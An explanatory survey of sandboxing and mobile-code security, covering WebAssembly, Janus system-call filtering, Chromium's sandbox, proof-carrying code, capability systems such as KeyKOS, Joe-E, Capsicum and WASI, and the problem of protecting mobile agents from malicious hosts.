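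WebAssembly programs are still slower than native ones. In *Not So Fast* (2019), Jangda and colleagues found that a standard set of large programs ran on average 45% slower in that year's Firefox and 55% slower in Chrome than as ordinary machine code. Most of the slowdown came from less efficient translation and some of the checks, so isolation accounts for only part of it, and the figures are not directly comparable with the 4% or 7% for rewritten code. Version 3.0 of the standard, finished in September 2025, adds 64-bit addresses for programs that need more memory. A browser cannot set aside every possible 64-bit address, so it generally has to insert explicit checks into these programs, which slows them down.

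All the main browsers run WebAssembly in 2026. Since 2021, Firefox has also used it for the purpose Wahbe and colleagues had in mind, confining several of its C and C++ libraries, such as its spelling checker, by compiling them to WebAssembly first.

Native Client's verifier examined the final machine code, so a compiler bug could not break the isolation. A browser instead validates a WebAssembly module before translating it into machine code, which adds the translator to the trusted computing base. Isolation also does not fix bugs in the program itself, so an attacker who exploits one in an isolated image decoder can still control the image it returns.

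### Filtering requests to the operating system

A program cannot delete a file or open a network connection by computation alone. It must make a system call, a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) concluded in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* that a program can do little harm if something controls its system calls, so they did not restrict what it did within its own memory.

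They worried about helper applications, the separate programs that browsers of the time used to open documents and films. One of these, Ghostscript, displayed PostScript files. It had more than 60,000 lines of code, and older versions let a malicious document read and write the user's files. Rewriting every helper was unrealistic, so the group built Janus, a program of about 2,100 lines that ran existing helpers unchanged under the Solaris version of Unix.

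When a helper makes a system call that Janus is watching, Solaris pauses the helper and wakes Janus. Janus checks the call and its arguments against a list of policy modules, each of which can allow the call, deny it or do neither. A later module normally overrides an earlier one, and Janus denies any call that no module has allowed. In the sample policy, a helper can use one directory freely, read a few shared files elsewhere, and connect only to a protected version of the screen.

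To save time, Janus did not check calls that read or wrote a file, because a program must first open the file and Janus had already checked that call. The group tested Janus with nine short films and seven PostScript documents and found no significant slowdown. Brewer (1998), who co-wrote the Janus paper, sums up the aim as "safety not correctness" in the lecture notes *Advanced Topics in Operating Systems*. The helper may malfunction, as long as it harms nothing else.

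A filter of this kind is harder to build than it looks. Garfinkel, in *Traps and Pitfalls*, a 2003 paper, reports what went wrong over several versions of Janus. The worst problems arose because Janus checked a request at one moment and the kernel carried it out at a later one. Suppose the policy lets a program write to /tmp/foo and /tmp/bar but only read /tmp/baz, and /tmp/foo is a link that leads to /tmp/bar:

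1. One process in the sandbox asks to open /tmp/foo for writing.
2. Janus follows the link to /tmp/bar and approves.
3. A second process in the sandbox changes the link so that it leads to /tmp/baz.
4. The kernel opens /tmp/foo and gives the first process write access to /tmp/baz.

Two processes that share memory can do the same with the file name itself, by overwriting it after Janus has read it.

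Janus also kept its own record of information the kernel already stored, such as which of two network protocols each of a program's connections used. The record became inaccurate when a program copied one connection over another using a call Janus's developers had not considered. They were experienced Unix programmers, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later.

Even denying a system call can be dangerous. Some server programs start with full privileges and then make a system call to give them up. If the sandbox denies that call and the program does not check the result, the program keeps running with full privileges. Garfinkel found that several common programs failed to check.

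Most of these errors arise because the filter and the kernel can interpret the same request differently. Later versions of Janus therefore moved the interception into the kernel. A module of under 2,000 lines copied a call's arguments into the kernel's own memory before Janus examined them, so no other process could change them afterwards. Linux now has a built-in mechanism, seccomp-bpf. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* explains that a process gives the kernel a small filter program, which the kernel runs at every system call to allow or refuse it. The filter receives arguments as numbers and cannot look up the file name that an argument points to, so changing the name cannot trick it, but it also cannot allow one file and refuse another.

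### The browser's own sandbox

Goldberg and colleagues suggested running a whole browser under Janus, since a browser is also a large program that handles untrusted data. They saw that this would be difficult because a browser needs many privileges, including wide access to the network.

Google addressed this problem by splitting its browser in two. Barth, Jackson and Reis describe the design of Chromium, the open-source program behind Chrome, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*. The rendering engine, which interprets web pages and runs their scripts, works in a process with very few rights. A second process, the browser kernel, deals with the operating system. When the rendering engine needs something from outside, it sends a message to the browser kernel, which grants or refuses the request.

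The rendering engine was the right part to confine. In a blog post, Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) report that it contained about 70% of the most serious browser vulnerabilities, those that let an attacker run any code. They acknowledge that counting vulnerabilities is not an ideal measure of security.

The sandbox uses the security features each operating system provides. *Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano, 2009) reports that on Windows the rendering engine runs with a restricted identity, on its own invisible desktop, and in a group of processes with limited rights. On Linux, Chromium uses two layers. One cuts the process off from most resources, and the other, seccomp-bpf, leaves it fewer system calls through which to attack the kernel.

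To take over the computer, an attacker now usually needs two flaws, one to run code in the rendering engine and another to escape the sandbox. Attackers still find the first kind regularly. ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in how Chrome handled style sheets, which let a web page run an attacker's code inside the sandbox. In 2025, Google fixed eight Chrome flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

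The boundary has bugs too. INCIBE's May notice, *CVE-2026-8580* (2026), describes a memory error in Mojo, the system that carries messages between Chrome's processes. A web page could potentially exploit the error to escape the sandbox. Google rated the flaw as medium, but it scored 9.6 out of 10 on the standard scoring system. A browser cannot remove this risk by blocking the messages, because the rendering engine needs them to work.

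At first the sandbox protected the user's files much better than it protected one website from another, since a single process might hold pages from several sites. This weakness became urgent in January 2018, when researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks. A modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. It undoes the results of a wrong prediction, but the work still affects timing in ways a program can measure. Code can use these timing differences to infer the contents of memory that a software check forbids it to read, a covert channel in Lampson's sense. Later that year Chrome began giving each site its own process on desktop computers. Spectre weakened the case for relying on software checks alone, and a WebAssembly module in Chrome is now confined by the process sandbox as well as by those checks.

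### Proof-carrying code

Fault isolation and Janus both do some of their checking while the program runs. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted to finish all the checking beforehand. In their method, proof-carrying code, the producer supplies a formal proof along with the program:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It contains rules for turning a program into a logical statement, the axioms and rules that a proof may use, and a precondition, which is what the host promises will be true when the program starts.
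2. The producer applies the rules to its machine code. The resulting statement, the verification condition, is true only if the code never breaks the policy.
3. The producer proves the statement and attaches the proof to the code.
4. The host works out the verification condition again from the code it received, and checks that the attached proof really proves it.
5. If so, the host runs the code at full speed with no further checks.

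Necula and Lee's simplest example concerns a table inside the kernel. Each entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes later, a data word. A visiting program may read both parts of its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The kernel puts the address of the entry in register r0 and promises:

Pre = readable(r0) ∧ readable(r0 + 8) ∧ (mem[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8))

Here ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies", and mem[r0] is the tag. (The full version also says that r0 holds a valid number.) The visiting program adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it. To find the verification condition, the host goes through the program from the last instruction to the first. Each read adds a requirement that the address be readable, and each write that it be writable. A branch makes the requirements after it conditional. For this program, the result is that for every value of r0 and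 every state of memory:

Pre ⇒ readable(r0 + 8) ∧ readable(r0) ∧ (mem[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8))

Everything on the right is already in the precondition, so the proof is short, and the host checked it in 1.4 milliseconds. If an attacker removes the instruction that tests the tag, the last requirement becomes just writable(r0 + 8), which does not follow from the precondition. The old proof does not prove this new statement, and the attacker cannot write one that does because the statement is false.

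When a program comes with a proof instead of a signature, it does not matter who wrote it, or even whether somebody altered it on the way, as long as the altered program still comes with a valid proof. The proof checker can also be small. Necula and Lee's was about five pages of C, and they suggested that anyone who distrusted it could write their own.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters. These are small programs that a user installs in the kernel to pick out certain packets, the units in which data crosses a network. The policy had four rules. A filter could read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, branch only forwards, and not touch certain registers. Because a program that never branches backwards must end, the policy also ruled out endless loops. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the machine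 language of the DEC Alpha:

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Internet Protocol (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

They ran the filters on a record of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The proved filters were about 25% faster than the same filters with fault isolation, and about ten times faster than filters in the standard Berkeley system, which interpreted each instruction and checked it as it ran. The TCP filter's speed made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley version, and after 28,000 compared with fault isolation, which is 28 seconds of traffic at the 1,000 packets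 a second they had counted on the network.

The comparison, if anything, favored fault isolation. Fault isolation could not track the exact length of each packet, so Necula and Lee let the fault-isolated filters read the whole 2,048-byte block containing the packet. Proofs can express finer rules than "stay within this segment", such as the rule about the tag. But the packet filters were also an easy test for proof-carrying code, because they were tiny, had no loops, and ran so often that even a small saving in time mattered.

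Writing the proofs was the weak point. The proof-finding program took 5 to 10 seconds per filter and sometimes needed a person to add a fact of arithmetic. Loops were harder because the producer must supply an invariant, a statement that is true on every pass through the loop, and finding one can take insight. Necula and Lee wrote the invariant by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine, which ran twice as fast as the kernel's own C version. They warned that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program, although theirs had not.

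*Mobile code security* (Rubin and Geer, 1998) compared proof-carrying code with sandboxes, signatures and firewalls. It considered the ability to prove safety properties an important part of the defence, but judged the method "not yet ready for prime time". That judgement held for a long time. Java adopted a mild form of the idea in 2006, when its compilers began adding type information to class files so that the verifier had less to infer. Since 2014 Linux has accepted small programs into its kernel in a format called eBPF, but it requires no proof, and its verifier must determine whether each program is safe. This is easier for the people who write the programs, but it puts a large and complicated analysis in the trusted computing base, and researchers have repeatedly found exploitable bugs there.

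### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs about larger programs used to take years. In 2009, the team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, reported that the work took roughly 20 person-years. Few producers of a calendar or an image viewer would put that much work into a proof.

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems learned to write long machine-checked proofs, including proofs of research-level mathematics. This removes much of the obstacle that Necula and Lee described. An AI system can propose a loop invariant, try it, and replace it if the proof fails, at a cost that would be practical for ordinary software. The host need not trust the AI system, because a wrong proof fails the check. For the same reason, it did not have to trust Necula and Lee's proof-finding program, which they called a toy. Long proofs take the host longer to check, so their size matters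 more for a program that runs once than for a packet filter that runs a thousand times a second.

Even if proofs are easy to produce, someone still has to write the policy. Four rules were enough for a packet filter because its job is narrow. For Birch Software's calendar, someone would have to define in logic which deletions are legitimate and which information may go to Birch's servers. An AI system could draft these rules, but a person would still have to judge whether they matched what Alice wanted. A dishonest producer could also use AI to search for programs that satisfy a published policy but still do harm.

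A proof also covers only the parts of the machine that it describes. Necula and Lee deliberately left out the processor's cache and timing, which was reasonable for packet filters in 1996. Spectre attacks use those features, so a program with a valid proof of memory safety could still leak data through them.

### Permitted but unwanted

Suppose Alice installs Birch's calendar and allows it to change the files in its own directory and to contact Birch's servers. One night it deletes all her appointments and sends a copy of them to an advertiser through Birch's servers.

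Fault isolation would not prevent this, because the calendar stays inside its segments and performs each file operation through an approved entry point. A system-call filter would let the calendar delete files in a permitted directory and connect to a permitted server. The calendar could even carry a correct proof that it touches no other files and contacts no other machine. Alice would lose her appointments even if each of these mechanisms worked correctly.

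A stricter policy could help with the deletion, for instance by requiring Alice to click each time. The copying is harder to rule out, because a calendar that synchronises between her phone and her computer has to send the same appointments to the same server. The two cases differ in what Birch does with the appointments afterwards, on a machine that Alice's host does not control.

Rubin and Geer pointed out that even under the strictest policy, an applet could display a convincing request for a password and send whatever the user typed back to its own server. They thought only educating users would help.

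## What do capability systems do differently?

Most mechanisms described so far let a program request anything and then check whether to allow it. Birch's calendar can request Alice's thesis, and a security manager or a system-call filter has to block the request. In a capability system, the calendar has no way to request the thesis unless it has received a reference to that file.

Such an unforgeable reference is called a capability, as in the design that the Princeton team considered for Java. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of these systems, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966 while working on computers that ran many users' programs at once. Their paper *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* gives each running computation a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory,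 and specifies what the computation may do with it. For example, R allows reading and RW allows reading and writing.

A program refers to a segment by its position in the program's own list, as in "word 20 of segment 3". If the list has five entries, the program cannot refer to any memory outside those five segments. One person can run several computations with different lists, so Alice's spelling checker need not have the same rights as her word processor.

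### Lists and references

In 1971 Butler Lampson described access rights as a table, now called the access matrix. A small one might look like this:

| | Letter | Thesis | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processor | read, write | read, write | read |
| Spelling checker | read | | read |
| Backup program | read | read | |

Most operating systems store the table by column. They store the letter with a list of who may use it, called an access control list. A capability system stores the table by row, so the spelling checker holds one reference to the letter and another to the dictionary.

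Access control lists and capabilities contain the same information, but programs use them differently. With access control lists, a program supplies a file's name, and the system finds the file and checks whether the requester is on its list. With capabilities, the program supplies a reference to the file, and having that reference is enough to get access.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone deemed worthy. To open a file, a Unix program gives the file's name but no credentials, and whether the request succeeds depends on who is running the program. The viewer that deleted Alice's thesis relied on ambient authority, since it only had to name the thesis.

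### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The best-known argument against ambient authority is a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy says he changed only inessential details.

1. Tymshare's customers used a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded which language features people used in a file named (SYSX)STAT.
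2. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.
3. The compiler could also produce debugging output, and the user chose the name of the file for it.
4. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL.
5. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system saw that the compiler had its license and let it write over the bills.

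The user had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler had that right only because it needed to write usage statistics. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources and could not keep them separate.

Let U be the set of files the user may write and C the set the compiler may write. The operating system let the compiler write to a file f if

f ∈ U ∪ C.

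The billing file was in C, so the request succeeded. The system should have checked debugging output against U and statistics against C, but the request contained only a file name and did not show its purpose.

Tymshare could have reduced C to the statistics file alone. That would have protected the bills, but a user could then have named (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. The compiler's proper request and the harmful one would both have been

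allow(user, compiler, write, (SYSX)STAT).

Basing the check on both the program and the user would have stopped Alice's viewer, but it doesn't help here because the same program makes both requests for the same user.

Hardy also considers having the compiler inspect the name it receives. It could refuse files in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse everything in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. If it refused only (SYSX)BILL, somebody would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared.

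Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, much like Java's later privileged blocks. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also controlled access to things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and the user would supply a reference to the output file instead of its name. The compiler would use its own reference to write statistics and the user's reference to write debugging output. A user who had no reference to the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. Someone with legitimate access to a file in SYSX could pass a reference to it without the compiler needing a special rule.

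Both the Java logging class that overwrote a password file and IntraApp, the signed ActiveX control, were confused deputies of this kind. Capabilities make such confusion less likely but don't rule it out. Miller and colleagues point out that someone who tries every key on the ring until a door opens can be confused too.

### How to give a program less

Working out what a visiting program could ever reach requires knowing how references spread. In the slides *From E to EcmaScript and back again*, Mark Miller, a designer of capability languages, lists four ways one object can get a reference to another. It can hold the reference from the start, receive it from its creator, create the other object itself, or be introduced to the other object by a third that can already reach both.

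If a host starts a program with no references, the program can get only those that the host, or something the host has connected it to, passes on. This works only if type safety stops the program from forging references. The language must also have no global variables or library functions that give any code access to resources. Ordinary Java fails this second condition because any code can name a file and get an object for reading or deleting it.

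A host can also pass on a weaker version of a reference it holds, which is called attenuation. It wraps the original in a new object that offers only some of the original's operations. For example, a read-only view of a letter might allow the text to be read but not changed. Whoever receives the view cannot access the letter directly.

A host can withdraw access later if it puts an intermediary between the visitor and the letter. Miller and colleagues describe doing this with two objects, here called F and R. The visitor gets F, which forwards every request to R, and R passes it on to the letter. The host keeps control of R and can make R drop its reference to the letter. F then stops working for the visitor and for anyone the visitor has given it to. David Redell described this method in 1974.

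### A spelling checker with one document

Suppose Alice wants to check a letter with a stranger's spelling checker, without letting it read her whole disk. In a capability system it could work like this:

1. Alice chooses the letter in the "Open" dialog. The dialog belongs to the system and can see all her files, but it gives her word processor a reference only to the one she picked.
2. The word processor creates a restricted view of the letter. The view has one operation that returns the text and another that underlines a word.
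3. It places an intermediary in front of this view, so that it can withdraw access later.
4. It starts the checker with two references, one to the intermediary and one to a read-only dictionary.
5. The checker reads the text, finds "recieve" and underlines it.
6. When Alice closes the letter, the word processor cuts the connection.

A malicious checker can underline the wrong words, but it can't delete Alice's thesis, because it has no reference to the thesis and no function that turns a file name into a reference. It also can't send the letter to whoever wrote the checker, because nobody gave it a network connection.

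Alice never had to write a policy or answer a security question. This kind of dialog, called a powerbox, treats her choice of a file as the decision to grant access. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro argue in *The Structure of Authority* that least authority has to include enough for the program to do its job, at the time the program needs it. They criticise systems that instead add rights one at a time through "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes".

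Withdrawing access doesn't erase what the checker has already read. If Alice uses the same running checker on a second document, it still has the data it read from the first. *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) solves this problem for a similar case, a downloaded plug-in that decodes images. The plug-in receives an image as plain bytes and returns a picture, and the Joe-E language guarantees that it cannot store anything between calls. A buggy or malicious decoder can corrupt the image it is decoding, but it can't copy part of one image into another.

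Some checkers do their work on a server, so they need both the letter and a network connection. Once Alice grants both, capabilities cannot control what the server's owner does with her text.

### KeyKOS and the capability languages

Tymshare began developing a capability operating system in 1975 to provide very accurate accounting, round-the-clock service and protection for customers who did not trust one another. The system, KeyKOS, ran its first production applications in January 1983. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz, Hardy and colleagues, describes it.

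KeyKOS controls access only through capabilities, which it calls keys. Programs communicate by sending messages through keys, and each message can carry up to 4,096 bytes of data and four keys. Only the kernel can read the bits that make up a key, so programs cannot forge one. A program also needs a key to use processor time and another to obtain storage. A program that loops forever therefore uses up only the processor time its key provides, unlike a looping Java applet.

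Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of the system's storage. He said capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. By the early 1990s the KeyKOS kernel had about 20,000 lines of C. Several IBM machines ran it for more than three years without losing their running programs, even through power failures.

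Programming languages can apply the same rules to the objects inside a program. Miller and others created the language E in the late 1990s for programs spread over several machines. In 2010, Joe-E applied these rules to Java by removing features. Every Joe-E program is also a valid Java program, but a verifier rejects any source file that breaks Joe-E's extra restrictions, which forbid machine-code methods, changeable global variables, and using reflection to reach private fields.

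Java's standard library took more work because so much of it gives out ambient authority. Mettler and colleagues had to go through it and allow only what was safe, which they call taming. For instance, a reference to one file had an operation that returned the directory above it. A program could repeat this until it reached the top of the disk, so they removed the operation. Another way of opening a file was safe unless the program left the directory blank, which let it open any file on the computer. They replaced it with a version that checks for this.

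They call the difficulty of this work "a substantial weakness" in their approach. An earlier review of a browser written in E found several unsafe library operations that its designers had let through by mistake.

### Caja and scripts from strangers

Caja applied capabilities to JavaScript, the most common mobile code on the Web. Websites wanted to include other people's small applications in their pages, but a script can normally read and change everything on the page it runs in. Miller, Samuel and colleagues designed Caja to let sites accept such scripts safely (*Caja*, 2008).

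In *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja*, West (2008) explains from a web developer's point of view why it was hard to make scripts on a web page safe. Every element of a page has a reference to the element that contains it, so a script that gets one button can follow these references up to the whole document. The objects that report mouse clicks contain dangerous references too. To make a script safe just by removing things, he writes, "you have to throw out practically everything of practical use".

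Caja instead used a server to translate each script into a version that could access only what the surrounding page gave it. According to Awad, one of Caja's developers, in *Google Caja*, Yahoo and MySpace used early versions in 2008, and Google used it for a while in Apps Script, its tool for automating documents. The translator was complex, and the translated scripts ran more slowly than the originals. The next version of JavaScript removed much of the need for translation. Miller, in *Secure Distributed Programming On EcmaScript 5 HTML5 Platforms*, ranks the old version among the hardest object-oriented languages to secure and the new one among the easiest. Google archived the Caja project in January 2021.

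### Capsicum

Unix already had something close to a capability. When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. The program can pass this descriptor to another program. Watson, Anderson and colleagues built on this in *Capsicum* (2010), an extension for the Unix-like system FreeBSD.

A program under Capsicum starts normally, opens what it needs, and then makes the system call cap_enter. From then on, neither it nor any program it starts can open a file by its full name or use the other system-wide lists of names, and it cannot undo the call. It can still use its descriptors, and Capsicum has about 60 separate rights that can limit what each descriptor allows. If the program has a descriptor for the directory /lib, it can open the file libc.so.7 inside it, but it cannot open ../etc/passwd because that path leads out of the directory.

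The easiest program to convert was tcpdump, which displays network traffic and had a long history of security flaws. Two added lines made it enter the restricted mode just before it began reading packets. Tests then showed that it could still read the user's keystrokes. It also could no longer look up the names of machines, because it didn't open the files needed for that until the first lookup. Fixing both problems took further changes.

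Moving the risky part of the compression program gzip into a separate sandbox took 409 new lines, about 16% more code. The new version at first ran surprisingly fast because the developers had forgotten to pass the user's chosen compression level into the sandbox, so it was using the wrong method.

Watson and colleagues also compared the ways of sandboxing Chromium that existed at the time:

| System and mechanism | Lines of code | Weakness they found |
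|---|---|---|
| Windows access lists | 22,350 | Network connections and many USB sticks unprotected |
| Linux, restricted directory | 605 | Network open; needs a helper with full privileges |
| Linux, original seccomp | 11,301 | Can read any file |
| Linux, SELinux policy | 200 | All sandboxes share one set of broad rights |
| Mac OS X, Seatbelt | 560 | Broad rights; policy kept apart from the code |
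| FreeBSD, Capsicum | 100 | Depends on Chromium's existing division into processes |

Capsicum's own designers made this comparison of line counts, which are a poor measure of how well a sandbox works. The counts do show how much effort it took to build a sandbox from tools designed to protect users from one another. Capsicum has been part of FreeBSD since version 9.0, released in 2012.

### WebAssembly outside the browser

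WebAssembly programs that run outside a browser need a standard set of host functions for files, clocks and networks. Mozilla's *Standardizing WASI* (2019) announced one, the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI). WASI's *Security* page states that a program has no ambient authority and can do only what the host explicitly grants.

In the first version of WASI, the host opens certain directories before it starts the program and passes in their descriptors, as in Capsicum. The program cannot request others. In version 0.2, each program also contains a list of the kinds of access it needs, so a host can see that a spelling checker needs network access before running it. The host can also supply its own implementation of a function, such as one that connects only to approved servers. WASI's design principles call this interposition, and it is a form of attenuation.

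WASI 0.3, released in June 2026, made control over network access less precise. In version 0.2, a program had to pass a network reference each time it opened a connection. Version 0.3 removed the reference, and the host now grants network access to a whole component, which is a separately packaged part of a program. Every library inside that component can use the network without being passed a reference. A developer who wants to keep one library offline has to package it as a separate component.

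The protection also depends on the host. According to the documentation for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, programs can escape the file restrictions in its version of WASI. Google's Fuchsia operating system also uses capabilities, and its *Design principles* include "No ambient authority". Researchers have applied capabilities to AI agents, as in the CaMeL system.

### Revocation, confinement and equivalence

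By 2003 many researchers believed that nobody could revoke a capability, that capability systems could not confine information, and that they were just inverted access lists. Miller and colleagues wrote *Capability Myths Demolished* to refute all three beliefs. Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread* that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper.

The intermediary answers the objection about revocation. The visitor keeps its reference to F, so nobody has literally revoked anything, but that reference no longer gives it access to the letter. Miller and Shapiro explain in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier analyses had looked only at which object holds a reference to which, and had ignored what the objects in between might do. The host does have to plan ahead, because it cannot insert an intermediary after handing out a direct reference to the letter. The owner of an access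 list, by contrast, can cross out a name at any time.

The objection about confinement goes back to a 1984 paper by Earl Boebert. In his example, a secret program may read from a public area of memory but not write to it, a rule meant to keep it from leaking anything. A public program, which may write there, stores its own write capability in the public area. The secret program reads that capability and can then copy secrets into public memory. The Princeton team later raised a similar worry about capabilities in Java.

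Miller and colleagues reply that Boebert's attack works only if programs can read capabilities as if they were ordinary data. KeyKOS and nearly all other capability systems keep the two apart, so they can let the secret program read data from public memory without letting it take capabilities from there. Two programs cannot exchange capabilities unless they are already connected. Researchers had formally verified this kind of confinement for EROS, a successor to KeyKOS. This confinement does not close the covert channels that Lampson described, which don't depend on passing capabilities.

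The access matrix can't show that access lists and capabilities are equivalent, because it records who has which rights at one moment but leaves out how programs name things and how rights change. Miller and colleagues point out that systems with access lists usually assign rights to each person, while capability systems can give every running program its own rights. They acknowledge that this is partly custom, and Lampson had suggested lists that named individual processes. The difference they say cannot be removed is that a name alone carries no authority in a system with access lists, and the confused deputy problem depends on this difference.

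Jerry Leichter, who had also argued with Authenticode's architect, admired the paper but thought that, as a polemic, "it cheats a bit" by answering each complaint about capabilities with an extension to the model. Frantz (2015), who had worked on KeyKOS, quotes him in a mailing-list reply and concedes "an overtone of annoyance that these myths persist". Leichter's criticism is weak on revocation, because Redell had published a method for revoking capabilities almost 30 years earlier. It is fairer on equivalence, because the paper compares access lists as people commonly used them with the best capability designs.

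### Rewriting and auditing

The practical objections have held up better. Existing programs open files by name, so programmers have to change them. Joe-E's designers did not try to convert old Java code, and said most of it would break their rules. Watson and colleagues call programming effort the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches, because the developer has to turn one program into several that exchange messages.

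The effect of capability systems on auditing is harder to judge. An administrator can find out who can read Alice's letter by looking at its access list. In a capability system, the administrator has to trace every reference that leads to the letter, including those that pass through other programs. Capsicum's designers acknowledge that it also has no separate policy that a person or a tool could examine. However, a separate policy can stop matching the code.

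Capabilities make it easier to determine what a particular piece of code can do, which is usually what matters with a stranger's program. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a log that lets other code add entries but never change or delete them. In Joe-E, a reviewer can confirm this by reading the few lines that define the log. In ordinary Java, the reviewer would have to read the entire program, because any part of it might use reflection to get at the log's contents.

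Hardy thought capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, and warned that adding them to older mechanisms could combine the disadvantages of both. Even so, capabilities have mostly been adopted as additions to existing systems. Capsicum became part of an existing Unix system, while KeyKOS and its successors never displaced Unix or Windows. WASI had an advantage over Capsicum because developers have to recompile their programs for WebAssembly anyway, and the standard libraries can hide much of the change to capabilities.

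## Can a travelling program be protected from the computer it visits?

Sandboxes, signatures and capabilities protect a host from the programs that visit it. None of them solves the malicious-host problem, which is how to protect a mobile agent from its host. Yee noted in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* (1997) that most researchers had concentrated on protecting the server, although a malicious server could see everything inside a visiting agent.

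### Telescript, Agent Tcl and Aglets

General Magic, a Californian company, designed Telescript for an "electronic marketplace", a public network where programs called agents would shop for people. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes the network as a collection of places, such as a ticket office or a florist. An agent travels between them with the instruction "go", supplying a ticket that names the destination and the terms of the trip. If the trip succeeds, the agent's next instruction runs at the destination, where the agent can use "meet" to deal with the shop's resident agent. Each agent has an authority, the person or organisation it represents, which it can neither hide nor falsify. It also has a permit that limits what it may do and how many resources it may use.

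White argued that agents could be faster than remote procedure calls, in which one computer asks another to run a procedure and waits for the answer. To delete old files from a server with such calls, a user's computer makes one call to list the files and one more for each deletion. Deleting n files takes 2(n + 1) messages, or 102 for 50 files, while an agent needs only the message that carries it to the server. White considered customisation even more important, because agents would let users add functions to a public server without persuading its operator to install anything.

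Dartmouth College's Agent Tcl, later renamed D'Agents, appeared publicly in 1995. Like Telescript, it saved an agent's complete state, so an agent could leave in the middle of a loop and continue from the same point elsewhere. IBM's Aglets ran on standard Java, which could not save a program's position. Aglets therefore called one method before a move, to let the agent clean up, and others on arrival to restart it (Gray, Cybenko and colleagues, *Mobile Agents*, 2000). An aglet kept its data, but its programmer had to make it record where it had stopped.

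### A shopping trip to three hosts

Farmer, Guttman and Swarup of MITRE, a US research organisation, used an airline booking to show what could go wrong. In a slightly changed version of their example, Alice wants two seats. Her agent collects fares from two competing airlines, then moves to a travel agency's computer to choose and book a flight.

| Host | What it can read | What it can change | What it can withhold |
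|---|---|---|---|
| First airline | Alice's dates, price limit and route | The number of seats | Its cheaper fares, or the agent itself |
| Second airline | All of that, and the first airline's fares | Those fares, and the agent's next instruction | Its cheaper fares, or the agent itself |
| Travel agency | Everything the agent has collected | The choice of flight | The booking, or the report to Alice |

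The first airline could raise the number of seats the agent is meant to book from two to 100. If the second airline is cheaper, the agent then reserves 100 seats there. That flight looks full, so real customers have to book with the first airline. The second airline could raise the first airline's fares in the agent's memory, or skip the comparison by moving the agent to the part of its program that chooses the second airline.

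*Security for Mobile Agents* recommends making important decisions only on a neutral host that the sender trusts, which is why the agent in this version visits the agency. It also recommends cryptographically signing anything that should not change, such as the number of seats. Each airline could encrypt its fares so that only Alice can read them and the next airline can't usefully alter them, but then the agent can't compare the fares until it gets home. *A Security Model for Aglets* (Karjoth, Lange and Oshima, 1997) also warns that a host can strip out data that earlier hosts added.

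### Impossible, easy and possible

Farmer and colleagues sorted the goals of mobile-agent security into three groups, on the assumption that the hosts might belong to competitors:

- **Impossible:** making sure that a host's interpreter is genuine, runs the agent correctly and to the end, and sends it where it asks to go; keeping its code and working data private; letting it carry a secret key; telling an agent from its clone.
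- **Easy with existing methods:** identifying the author and sender; detecting changes to the code; encrypting the agent between two cooperating hosts; letting a host decide what the agent may use.
- **Possible with new research:** languages in which every program is safe; privileges that vary during a trip; checks on whether an agent's state is safe; control over which hosts may act for the agent.

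The first group looked impossible because an agent is only data until an interpreter executes it. The interpreter has to read the agent's instructions to carry them out and write to its memory to record the results. If Alice sends a second program to inspect the interpreter, the same host can tamper with that program too. She could send test agents whose answers she already knows, but a careful cheat would behave well except in rare, profitable cases. She can't check a real agent's answer this way because she doesn't already know it.

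For the same reason, an agent can't safely carry Alice's credit card number. The group expected agents to make reservations and leave the payment to the customer's own computer.

### State appraisal

Farmer and colleagues proposed state appraisal, in which an agent's privileges depend on a check of its current state. A signature can protect an agent's code but not data that has to change during the trip.

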